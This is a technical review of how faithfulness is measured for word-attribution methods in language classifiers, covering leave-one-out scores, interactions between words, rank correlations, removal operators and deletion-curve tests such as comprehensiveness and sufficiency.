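A review of several hundred words has too many subsets of words to test them all, so Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, estimated the importance of interactions by masking random sets of words and fitting formulas to the model's outputs. Formulas with interactions predicted the output on new random masks up to about 20% more accurately than formulas that gave each word one fixed contribution.

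The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" illustrates the difference between a word's effect in context and its sentiment by itself. Methods that score single words mark "never" and "fails" as positive, although neither is positive by itself. Masking only "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative, so leave-one-out would also give "never" a high positive score. That score correctly predicts the effect of masking the word, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the model treats "never" as a positive word.

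A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), tested DistilBERT on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, two Llama models with 8 billion parameters on question answering, and a model that matches images with captions. Formulas with interactions predicted the outputs roughly 15% to 25% better on average than formulas without them. More masks kept improving the formulas with interactions, while the others levelled off. This suggests the simpler formulas were missing something about the model and weren't just short of data.

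Few interactions mattered. About 200 terms were enough for an accurate prediction on the film reviews, although even a 256-word review has 32,640 possible pairs. Butler and colleagues also used the formulas to choose words to remove. Removing the words changed the output over 20% more when the choice accounted for interactions than when it did not.

They found that important interactions usually come with important smaller terms. When they dropped one member from each of the strongest groups, over 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest. Words that matter together would therefore usually have noticeable effects of their own, but these are average effects over random masks, and leave-one-out can still miss them. In the redundant review, "superb" has an average effect of 2 but a leave-one-out score of 0.

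### Close to the full text

Random masks remove about half the words, while leave-one-out removes only one. Interactions could be weaker when nearly all the text is present, and Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that they are in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. They wanted to estimate all the leave-one-out values of a long prompt without running the model once for every token. To suppress tokens gradually, they give each one a weight w between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed), then write the model's output as a power series in these weights around the full prompt.

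The method works if the higher-order terms of the series shrink fast enough. Liaw and colleagues found that the terms shrank as they had assumed on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. This is evidence against complicated interactions near the full prompt, at least for that model and the small retrieval task they used. They suppressed tokens by gradually reducing the attention each one receives, and they caution that not every way of suppressing tokens makes the terms shrink like this.

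Rapidly shrinking terms don't rule out redundant pairs. For "superb" and "brilliant", the relevant part of the output is

4·(a or b) = 4·(1 − w_a·w_b).

The series has one second-order term and no higher-order terms, so it easily meets the assumption, but both leave-one-out scores are zero. A model can be simple enough for Liaw and colleagues to estimate its leave-one-out values with little computation and still have values that don't identify the most important words.

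Prompts for current models also contain more repetition than film reviews do. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated instructions, overlapping search results and old conversation turns. To avoid giving extra credit for repetition, its method scores each piece of a prompt by how much information that piece gives about the output once the rest of the prompt is known.

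Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a person who asks the way to a café. One passer-by says to turn left, a second repeats the advice, and a third says to turn right. They want the first to get most of the credit for the left turn and the second almost none. But if the first two give exactly the same information, neither adds anything once the other is known. Their own result gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, just as leave-one-out does for "superb" and "brilliant".

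The paper also claims that adding a redundant piece leaves the scores of the original pieces unchanged. That can't be true for an exact copy of a piece that had a positive score, because the copy reduces the original's score to zero. A score of zero is useful for choosing a single piece to cut, since removing one copy would be harmless, but cutting every piece that scores zero would remove every copy of the directions.

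*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark that trains language models on invented facts, so the correct documents to credit for each fact are known. Adding redundant documents consistently made attribution methods less accurate. This is only an analogy, because crediting a training document is a different task from scoring a token in a prompt. But the benchmark changes one property of the data at a time, unlike the comparison between SST and IMDB.

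## What else can raise or lower the score?

The leave-one-out correlation could mislead even if tokens never interacted. Most words in a text barely affect the output, yet the ranking among them can largely determine tau. Removing a word also leaves a damaged sentence, and the effect of that damage on the output is included in the word's score.

### Swapping unimportant words

The attribution in the five-word example swaps "film" and "surprisingly", which gives a tau of 0.8. If it also swapped "The" and "was", tau would fall to 0.6, although the leave-one-out scores of those two words differ by only 0.005. Swapping "good" and "surprisingly" in an otherwise correct list would also lower tau by 0.2, even though their scores differ by much more, 0.45.

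In a long text, most pairs are like "The" and "was". Suppose an attribution ranks the k most important of n words perfectly, and puts the rest below them in random order. Every pair that includes an important word agrees, and the other pairs cancel out on average, so the expected tau is

τ = 1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If an attribution ranks the five important words in a text correctly and orders the rest at random, Kendall's tau averages 0.45 for a text of 20 words and 0.06 for a text of 179. An attribution could therefore identify every word that matters in a 179-word film review and still have almost no correlation with the leave-one-out scores. If it instead ranked those five words last and the other 174 correctly, tau would be 0.89.

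Jain and Wallace answer this concern by pointing to their average network. They also argue that noise should have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores just as much.

Even so, attention may get the important words right. Gradients and leave-one-out scores are similar enough that they may agree even on which of two negligible words matters slightly more. The mean tau of 0.30 on IMDB could reflect weak agreement throughout the list, but an attribution would also average 0.30 on a 179-word review if it ranked the top 29 words perfectly and the other 150 at random. Tau doesn't distinguish between these cases, though the difference matters to someone reading a heat map.

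One remedy is to compare only the top k words. Jain and Wallace see two difficulties with this: choosing k, and computing a correlation between lists that contain different words. Counting the words the two lists share avoids the second difficulty but still requires choosing k, which can change the result. In the five-word example, the lists share all their words for k = 1, half for k = 2 and all for k = 3.

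A weighted tau keeps all the pairs but makes those near the top count for more:

τ_w = (weight of agreeing pairs − weight of disagreeing pairs) / total weight.

For example, each pair could have a weight of 1/r + 1/s, where r and s are the two words' leave-one-out ranks. Swapping "good" and "surprisingly" in an otherwise correct list then gives a score of 0.67, and swapping "The" and "was" gives 0.90. However, somebody has to choose the weights, and a steeper formula would give different scores. The weighting also depends on leave-one-out putting the right words at the top. It doesn't do so in the redundant review, where "superb" and "brilliant" would get the smallest weights.

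### Ties and rounding

Suppose the classifier in the five-word example rounded its probabilities to one decimal. It would output 0.9 for the sentence with or without any one of "The", "film" or "was". Those three words would have leave-one-out scores of zero, and tau-b for the attribution would fall from 0.8 to 0.60. An attribution with exactly the original leave-one-out order would get only 0.84, because it gives different ranks to three words that the rounded scores tie.

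Dividing by the number of untied pairs instead would let that attribution reach 1. But an attribution that gives "good" a score of 1 and every other word 0 would also reach 1, because it puts no untied pair in the wrong order.

Unrounded outputs rarely tie, so a difference of 0.000001 between two words counts as much as any other, even though it may come from the computer's arithmetic. A researcher can treat differences below some threshold as ties, but this is another form of rounding, and the choice of threshold affects the result.

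### Length and significance

If all orders of n words were equally likely and there were no ties, the standard deviation of tau would be

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))).

Tau has to be about twice this far from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The table compares this threshold, calculated for a text of average length, with Jain and Wallace's results for attention and leave-one-out.

| Data set | Average words | Tau needed for significance | Mean tau, BiLSTM | Texts with a significant tau |
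|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 14 | 0.39 | 0.43–0.44 | 59–61% |
| SST | 19 | 0.33 | 0.33–0.34 | 47% |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.10 | 0.30–0.31 | 98–99% |
| CNN | 761 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 95% |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.03 | 0.42–0.44 | 100% |

The mean tau on CNN is half that on SST, but tau is significant in twice as many texts. Text length also affects how much tau varies from text to text. On SST, its standard deviation is 0.19 to 0.20, and random rankings of 19 words would give 0.17. So the spread isn't good evidence that attention is faithful for some sentences and unfaithful for others.

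Beating a random order is also weak evidence that an attribution is faithful. An attribution that ranked punctuation and words like "the" last in every text would probably pass on long documents, even if it were computed without using the model. The formula may also be too lenient for real texts, because chance agreement is more common than it predicts if neighbouring words tend to have similar scores.

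### Damaged sentences

A better coefficient can't correct distorted leave-one-out scores. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) give the example "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token (a filler used to make texts the same length) lowers the probability to 0.890, so the comma gets a score of 0.089.

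Kim and colleagues attribute this to the altered sentence being out-of-distribution, or unlike the texts the model was trained on. Networks tend to be less confident about such inputs, so the comma's leave-one-out score reflects a drop in confidence that the gap caused.

Removing some words damages a sentence more than removing others. Removing "great" from "a great film" leaves good English, but removing "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves the sentence incomplete. This unevenness can change the order of the signed scores. If every gap lowered the probability by the same amount, the scores would all rise equally and their order wouldn't change.

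Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that treats every ungrammatical sentence as negative. Many words in a positive review would look important because deleting them breaks the grammar, while the same kinds of deletion in a negative review would leave the prediction unchanged. The scores would reflect the classifier's response to grammar more than the sentiment of the words.

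Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when a researcher replaces a word and a single trained model's output changes, the replacement is clearly the cause. Earlier researchers had worried that nobody could tell whether a drop came from the missing information or from the unfamiliar input.

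They think the problem is that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data. But a model's response to inputs unlike any in its training depends partly on other things, such as its random initial weights. They describe a BERT model trained to rate the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, which never occurred in that training, so every leave-one-out score subtracts an output that the model had no data to learn.

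They also measured how accuracy depends on the removal operator, which is the method used to remove tokens. They trained BERT and its variant RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2 with ten random seeds, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens with five operators. Each operator removed the same tokens, so any difference came from the operator. Using mask tokens and blocking attention reduced accuracy the least. For BERT on SST-2, replacing tokens with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens did. For RoBERTa on SST-2, deleting tokens reduced it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

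Leave-one-out usually does less damage than this. One word is 20% of a five-word sentence but 0.6% of a 179-word review. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that deleting a single word reduced a classifier's accuracy only marginally. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's predictions, but less so about the ranking. Removing the comma from "clearly, great fun" left the predicted label unchanged, but small changes in probability are enough to reorder most of a list.

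### Filling the gap with likely words

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to replace the token with words that could plausibly stand there. They hide the token and ask BERT how probable each possible word is in that position. They then run the classifier with each candidate whose probability is above 0.00001 and average the results:

output without token i = Σ p(w | the other tokens) · f(x with w in place of token i).

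After "clearly", BERT gives "a" a probability of 0.009 and "not" a probability of 0.002. With "not", the classifier's output falls to 0.457, but this hardly affects the average because "not" is so unlikely. Words that human raters marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding tokens. This is encouraging, but the comparison measures agreement with human labels, so it partly measures plausibility.

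Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring words in each sentence with words from BERT and measured how far the prediction fell. Their method beat those that use padding or unknown-word tokens. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result, then repeated the test with plain deletion and added a version of leave-one-out that also deletes words. In the table, a lower value means the prediction fell faster.

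| Way of scoring words (BERT, SST-2) | Test replaces words | Test deletes words |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing with likely words | 0.492 | 0.473 |
| Deleting | 0.507 | 0.424 |

As in Ju and colleagues' comparison, each method did better in the test that removed words the same way it did. On four other measures, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that the likely-word method was better than plain deletion.

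They also identified a weakness in the method itself. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the average consists almost entirely of the original sentence. If p is the probability of the original word and f̄ is the average output over the alternatives, the score on the probability scale is

f(x) − [p·f(x) + (1 − p)·f̄] = (1 − p)·(f(x) − f̄).

For "stepping", the likely-word method leaves only about 2% of the difference that the alternatives would make. The word's score stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised weights in the classifier. The method therefore gives low scores to words that BERT can predict, even if the classifier depends on them.

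Harbecke and Alt similarly sample replacements from BERT and compare the resulting scores with those from deletion, using RoBERTa classifiers. The mean Pearson's r was 0.60 on MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs like SNLI, and 0.52 on SST-2. It was only 0.25 on CoLA, where the model classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The low value is understandable because deleting a word can create the kind of error the model is meant to detect.

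The two methods also measure different things, since deletion shows the effect of removing a word and replacement shows the effect of putting another in its place. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending," deletion gave "forced" little importance, presumably because the remaining words are negative enough. Replacing it with "beautiful" or "warm" made the classifier almost certain that the review was positive, while "old" and "cold" left the prediction negative. An attribution can't match both the deletion and replacement results, even though neither is wrong.

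### Models that predict the next token

BERT was originally trained in part to fill in masked words, so its training inputs included mask tokens. Models that generate text are trained to predict the next token, usually without any mask tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested how such a model responds to different removal operators. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model, one fine-tuned for each classification task and the other tuned only to follow instructions.

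An altered sentence counted as out-of-distribution if its likelihood under the model was lower than that of 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of altered SST-2 sentences that met this definition, averaged over replacement rates from 10% to 50% of the tokens. The ranges cover three attribution methods used to choose which tokens to replace.

| How tokens are replaced | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
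|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Blocked attention | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Text written by an editor model | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

Hase and colleagues based their advice to use mask tokens or blocked attention on BERT and RoBERTa, and it doesn't apply to the instruction-tuned model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the low figures for the fine-tuned model to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to unnatural text, so the figures don't mean that its altered sentences were good English.

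The editor in the last row is a second language model that is told which label to aim for and fills the gaps with fluent text. The researchers mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution ranks highest and let the editor fill them in. They then increase the share in steps, up to 50%, until the prediction flips. An attribution counts as more faithful if the editor needs to change fewer tokens.

For the fine-tuned model, every way of replacing tokens gave a similar ranking of the attribution methods. For the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed well. This supports using fluent replacements, although the editors were trained similarly and could share faults. Editing also measures something different from removal, because the editor adds evidence for the other label. The editor may flip the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the model, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh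 acknowledge.

Leave-one-out did fairly well as an attribution method in this test. On SST-2 with the fine-tuned model, the editors had to mask 33% to 37% of the tokens when they used leave-one-out to choose them, and 44% to 46% when they chose at random. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from samples, did no better than random. On news topics with the instruction-tuned model, no attribution method consistently beat random choice.

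### When the operator decides the result

The choice of operator can reverse a ranking even in a model with no interactions. Picard, Boissin and colleagues prove this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline* (2024). For example, suppose a model computes 3x₁ + x₂ from an image of two pixels with values 1 and 4. Setting the pixels to zero one at a time lowers the output by 3 and 4 respectively, so the second pixel ranks higher. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to one pixel at a time changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first pixel ranks higher. An attribution with a tau of 1 under one operator therefore has a tau of −1 under the other.

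Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, replacing the highest-ranked pixels first. The ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on what they replaced the pixels with. They want a replacement that removes information but keeps the image similar to those the model was trained on. Among existing replacements, those that removed more information also produced images less similar to the training images.

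Realistic replacements also involve this trade-off. In one published example, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A generative model asked to fill in the missing background paints more snow, so the evidence remains in the picture. The same thing happens when "stepping" is removed from before "stone" and BERT fills the gap with the same word. For each classifier, Picard and colleagues instead construct a replacement image that produces no activity in the layer before the output. This improved the trade-off, but their work covers only images.

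*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) has the broadest comparison for language models. It evaluated attention and gradients on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English data sets and six other languages. For each text, Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution ranked highest. They removed the rest in two ways, by deleting them and by filling the gaps with passages from other texts, after filtering out words that indicate a label.

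They then measured what share of the prediction the kept tokens preserved. If the full text scores 0.78, an empty text 0.50 and the kept tokens 0.72, the share is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The attribution's win rate is the percentage of random sets it beats, so chance would give 50%.

Attention in the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4% on SNLI sentence pairs under deletion, but only 42.6% under replacement with text from other examples, so the choice of operator can make the same attribution look very good or worse than random. This 44-point gap was by far the largest across the 21 combinations of model and short-text data set. The next largest was 11 points, and the median difference was 1.7 points in favour of deletion.

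On the longer IMDB reviews, the difference was reversed for four of the seven models. With Llama 3.2, the win rate for attention was 71.3% under deletion and 91.8% under replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded fragment, while replacement preserves its length. If so, no fixed correction could convert results from one operator to the other.

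The random sets are a useful control because they undergo the same kind of damage as the attribution's tokens. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English results were below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call all of these "anti-faithful", which is too strong for some, because nine were within five points of 50% and some of the reported confidence intervals extend about that far in each direction. Other cases are clear. In one review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method selected "a" and did worse than every random set under both operators.

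Which method scores higher also depends on how many tokens the test keeps. For GPT-2 on German texts, gradients scored 54.5% and attention 47.2% when the test kept 10% of the tokens. When it kept 20%, gradients scored 46.2% and attention 52.7%.

These results apply to leave-one-out only by analogy, because removing 80% of a text is far more drastic than removing one token. The random control doesn't carry over directly either, because a random ranking has an average tau of zero with any leave-one-out list, however badly the removals distort it. A tau above zero therefore doesn't show how much they distorted it.

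A researcher can still compute leave-one-out scores with two operators and correlate the two lists. Their correlation limits how well any attribution can match both, as with the disagreeing methods in Neely and colleagues' study. If the two lists have a tau of 0.5 with each other, no attribution's average tau with them can exceed 0.75.

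## Do tests that remove several tokens at once do better?

Deleting "superb" or "brilliant" alone doesn't change the output of the classifier

v = 4·(a or b) + 1·c + 0.1·d,

but deleting both lowers the log-odds by 4. A test that removes groups of tokens can therefore find evidence that the leave-one-out test misses. A long text has far too many groups to try them all, so each test has to choose some. Most either follow the order of the attribution's own scores or pick groups at random.

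### Deleting tokens in order

To draw a deletion curve, a researcher removes the token that an attribution ranks highest, then the second highest as well, and so on, recording the output each time. If the attribution has found the tokens that matter, the output falls early. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, summarise the curve by the average drop, which researchers call the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

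AOPC = (1/n) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top k tokens)], summing over k from 1 to n.

In 2020 DeYoung and colleagues proposed two widely used tests of this type. Comprehensiveness removes the top-ranked tokens, so a large drop is good. Sufficiency keeps only the top-ranked tokens, so a small drop is good. They average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Attanasio and colleagues based their preference for SHAP on these two tests.

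The table gives the drop in log-odds for the redundant review. The leave-one-out order is "funny", "film", "superb", "brilliant", and the Shapley order is "superb", "brilliant", "funny", "film".

| Top tokens (k) | Removed, leave-one-out order | Removed, Shapley order | Kept, leave-one-out order | Kept, Shapley order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
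| 3 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.075 | 3.525 | 2.025 | 0.575 |

The leave-one-out order scores better when one token is removed but much worse when two are removed. Sufficiency shows the difference with a single token, since the log-odds are 4 when only "superb" is kept and 1 when only "funny" is kept.

The advantage over rank correlation is larger in long texts. If a 179-word review contains the same two redundant words and the other words have almost no effect, the average drop is about 3.98 when the two words are ranked first and 0.02 when they are ranked last. Tau-b with the leave-one-out scores is almost the same in both cases.

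However, the ranking that scores best isn't always a sensible explanation. For sufficiency, the best ranking of the redundant review puts "brilliant" first and "superb" last, because keeping one of them is enough. The best ranking for comprehensiveness has both at the top, so no ranking can be best on both tests. Comprehensiveness has the same fault with the conjunction "must see". Removing "must" is enough to break the phrase, so the best ranking puts "must" first and "see" last, although the two words play identical roles in the formula.

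### What counts as a high score?

Edin and colleagues point out that an average drop of 0.25 could be excellent for one model and poor for another. They compare two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The inputs don't interact in either model, so the weights are the correct attribution. But their comprehensiveness is 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, only because the second relies on fewer inputs.

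Interactions between inputs also shift the range of possible scores. In another of their examples, a model adds 0.7 if either of two inputs is present and 0.3 if either of two others is. Its average drop ranges from 0.325 to 0.6, depending on the order of removal. If the model instead requires both inputs of each pair, the range is 0.65 to 0.925, so even the worst ranking for this model scores higher than the best ranking for the first.

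They propose rescaling the result by the lowest and highest values that any order could reach:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

For the redundant review, the limits are 1.575 and 3.525. The Shapley order scores 1.00 and the leave-one-out order scores 0.26. Half of the 24 possible orders score higher than the leave-one-out order, so on this test it does about as well as ranking the words at random.

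Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds an order one token at a time and keeps only the best few partial orders at each step. Redundancy can also make this search fail. If it keeps only one partial order, it starts with "funny", whose removal causes the largest single drop, and produces the leave-one-out order. The estimated upper limit is then 2.075, and the Shapley order gets a normalised score of 3.9, although the maximum should be 1. Keeping three partial orders fixes the error here.

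Keeping five partial orders was enough for most of their data sets, but the AG News texts needed 1,000. They suspect that some tokens in these texts have an effect only when removed together, but they haven't confirmed it. The search runs the model about B·n² times, where B is the number of partial orders kept, and took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a fast graphics processor.

Their experiments used twelve trained language models and eight attribution methods. On short restaurant and business reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Normalising often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, with taus as low as 0.25 between the model rankings before and after. Normalising had much less effect on the ranking of attribution methods within one model, where the taus were 0.81 to 0.99.

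Someone choosing an attribution method for a single model can therefore usually skip the normalisation. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared models without it, and their conclusions are less secure. The leave-one-out rank correlation doesn't have this particular problem, because for any model whose leave-one-out scores aren't tied, some ranking reaches 1 and its reverse reaches −1.

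### Adding up the scores of a group

A deletion curve uses only the order of the scores. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) also test their size. An attribution satisfies their condition, Sensitivity-n, if removing any group of n features changes the output by exactly the sum of the group's scores. For n = 1, only leave-one-out scores can satisfy it. When n is the number of features in the input, the scores must add up to the effect of removing all of them, as Shapley values do.

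In practice they take random groups of a given size and compute Pearson's r between the summed scores and the changes in output. With n = 1, this is the leave-one-out test with Pearson's r in place of a rank correlation. With n = 2, the redundant review has six groups:

| Group removed | Change in log-odds | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb, brilliant | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
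| superb, funny | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| superb, film | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| brilliant, funny | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| brilliant, film | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| funny, film | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The leave-one-out scores predict five of the six changes exactly but miss the largest one entirely, and their r is −0.21. The Shapley values are wrong for the four groups that contain only one of the redundant words, yet their r is 0.70.

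The result depends heavily on group size. The last column of the next table uses the effects of adding each token to an empty text, which are 4, 4, 1 and 0.1.

| Tokens removed together | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values | Effects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.29 | −0.51 |
| 2 | −0.21 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 3 | −0.51 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A different attribution scores highest in each row. The perfect scores in the first and last rows would occur with any classifier, because in both rows the test measures the same quantity as the attribution that scores 1. Removing one token measures its leave-one-out score, and removing all but one measures the remaining token's effect alone. Ju and colleagues' objection that a removal test is itself an attribution therefore applies to larger groups too.

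In the middle row, an r of 0.70 is the highest that any four scores could reach on those six groups, because the Shapley values, apart from a constant, are the best fit to the changes. That fit accounts for only 48% of the variation. A low correlation on groups of two can therefore mean either that the attribution is poor or that no list of one score per token could do well.

Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the methods they study, which include leave-one-out, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. These methods satisfy Sensitivity-n at every group size only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they all give the same scores. Edin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is present. Both scores must be zero to match the effect of removing one input, but they must add up to 1 to match the effect of removing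 both.

Ancona and colleagues sampled 100 groups of features at each size on trained networks, from a single feature up to about 80% of the input, and averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per data set. In every experiment, the correlation for leave-one-out scores started at 1 and fell steadily as the groups grew. They recommend leave-one-out for finding the few most important features, and integrated gradients or similar methods for effects that involve many features.

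One of their examples is an image of a handwritten zero. Deleting pixels in leave-one-out order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting them in integrated gradients order had changed it more. Integrated gradients had given high scores to the empty area in the middle of the zero. Their explanation is that removing any one pixel there has little effect, but removing several has more, much as with the two redundant words.

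They also trained a very shallow network on IMDB film reviews. All the methods agreed on it, and the correlation was close to its maximum at almost every group size. Each word in that network contributed independently of its context, so a leave-one-out test would have been sound. Researchers can therefore use group removal to check for interactions. If the leave-one-out scores in each random group add up to the effect of removing that group, this is direct evidence that interactions are weak for those texts and groups.

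### Mixing group sizes

A researcher can avoid choosing one group size by pooling groups of many sizes and checking whether the summed scores rank the outputs correctly. Across all 16 subsets of the redundant review, Spearman's rho is 0.81 for the Shapley values and 0.61 for the leave-one-out scores. The gap is smaller than before because leave-one-out scores "funny" and "film" correctly, which account for many of the differences between subsets.

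Pooling groups of different sizes still requires choosing how often each size appears. If the test drops each token with probability 0.5, most groups contain about half the text. If the probability is 0.05, the remaining text stays closer to the original, and the results are closer to leave-one-out results.

If the test uses the size of the errors instead of a correlation, the result depends on whether the errors are squared. The leave-one-out scores predict the effect of removal exactly for 12 of the 16 subsets and are off by 4 for the other four. The Shapley values are exact for eight subsets and off by 2 for the other eight. The average error is 1 for both. The average squared error is 4 for leave-one-out and 2 for Shapley, so the Shapley values do better only because squaring penalises large errors more.

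### Telling real attributions from random ones

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared six tests on trained models and found that they can contradict one another. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", sufficiency ranked leave-one-out first of four attributions and LIME last. A test that counts how many top-ranked tokens must be removed before the predicted label flips ranked LIME first and leave-one-out last.

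To decide which tests to trust, they paired real attributions with random scores for the same text. The real ones came from LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of gradients and integrated gradients. They define a test's diagnosticity as the percentage of pairs in which it gives the real attribution the better result. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of model (BERT or a simpler convolutional network) and data set (SST, IMDB or AG News).

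| Test | BERT | Convolutional network | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of tokens needed to flip the label | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top token flips the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The fourth test is the leave-one-out test with Pearson's r in place of a rank correlation. Chan and colleagues describe it as removing tokens "continuously", but their formula removes each token from the full text separately, then correlates the scores with the changes in probability.

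Its figures are also inflated, because leave-one-out was one of the six attributions and always gets a perfect correlation. If each of the six appeared equally often, leave-one-out was in a sixth of the pairs and had the higher correlation in all of them. The test would then have recognised the other five in only about 60% of their pairs on BERT and 65% on the convolutional network, where guessing would give 50%.

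Monotonicity removes tokens cumulatively and computes Pearson's r between each token's score and the output just before that token is removed. It is still vulnerable to redundancy: on the redundant review, the leave-one-out scores get an r of 1.00 and the Shapley values get 0.97. The calculation stops before the last token is removed, so it never includes the fall of 4 in the leave-one-out order. Removing several tokens at once is therefore not enough unless the test removes the right ones together.

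The two label-flipping tests discard too much information. Removing one token seldom changes the label, so the real and random attributions usually tie, and a tie doesn't count as a success. In the redundant review, no deletion takes the log-odds below zero, so every attribution gets the same result.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which need few model runs and did well at telling real attributions from random scores. They are a reasonable first choice. But that task is easy, and success at it doesn't show that a test can rank two real attributions correctly, which matters more to a researcher comparing new methods.

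### Removing part of every token

Comprehensiveness treats all the tokens it removes alike, so two attributions that choose the same top tokens get the same result, even if one gives nearly all the credit to a single token. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose soft erasure, which removes part of every token in proportion to its attribution score.

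Soft comprehensiveness sets each number in a token's vector to zero with a probability equal to the token's score, so a token with a score of 0.7 loses about 70% of its vector. Soft sufficiency keeps each number with that probability instead. Both results are divided by the effect of blanking out the whole text, to make them more comparable across models.

They repeated the comparison with random scores, using five attribution methods and four data sets. With the soft tests, diagnosticity rose from 0.39 to 0.53 for comprehensiveness and from 0.35 to 0.46 for sufficiency, but both values were still close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

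The results for the ordinary tests are also far below those of Chan and colleagues. For comprehensiveness with BERT, Zhao and Aletras got 41% on SST and 42% on AG News, while Chan and colleagues reported about 75% on both. Zhao and Aletras used different attribution methods, and their formulas count any rise in probability as zero, which could create ties that count against a test. Whatever the reason for the gap, a test's diagnosticity evidently depends on more than the test itself.

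In one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a medical abstract about the drug aliskiren, DeepLIFT's top 20% of tokens included the drug's name several times, along with repeated words such as "from" and "in". Removing them had slightly less effect than removing a random 20%, with scores of 0.81 and 0.85. They suggest that the random selection did well because its words were more varied. Removing the top-ranked tokens can therefore take out many copies of one piece of evidence and leave other evidence in place.

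In *Grad-ELLM*, Huang and Chan (2026) identify a problem that soft erasure introduces. When an attribution has a higher average score, the removal test removes more of the text and the retention test keeps more of it. An attribution that gives every token a score of 1 would remove everything in the first test and keep everything in the second, so it would get excellent results on both without identifying any important words.

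In their experiments on IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132. Five of the seven established methods kept 18 to 21 words and got about 0.09. The random scores may have scored higher simply because they kept about four times as much text.

Huang and Chan correct for this by adjusting the scores so that every attribution removes the same amount on average. They raise each score to a power α, chosen so that the average of the adjusted scores equals a target π. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results by the area under the curve.

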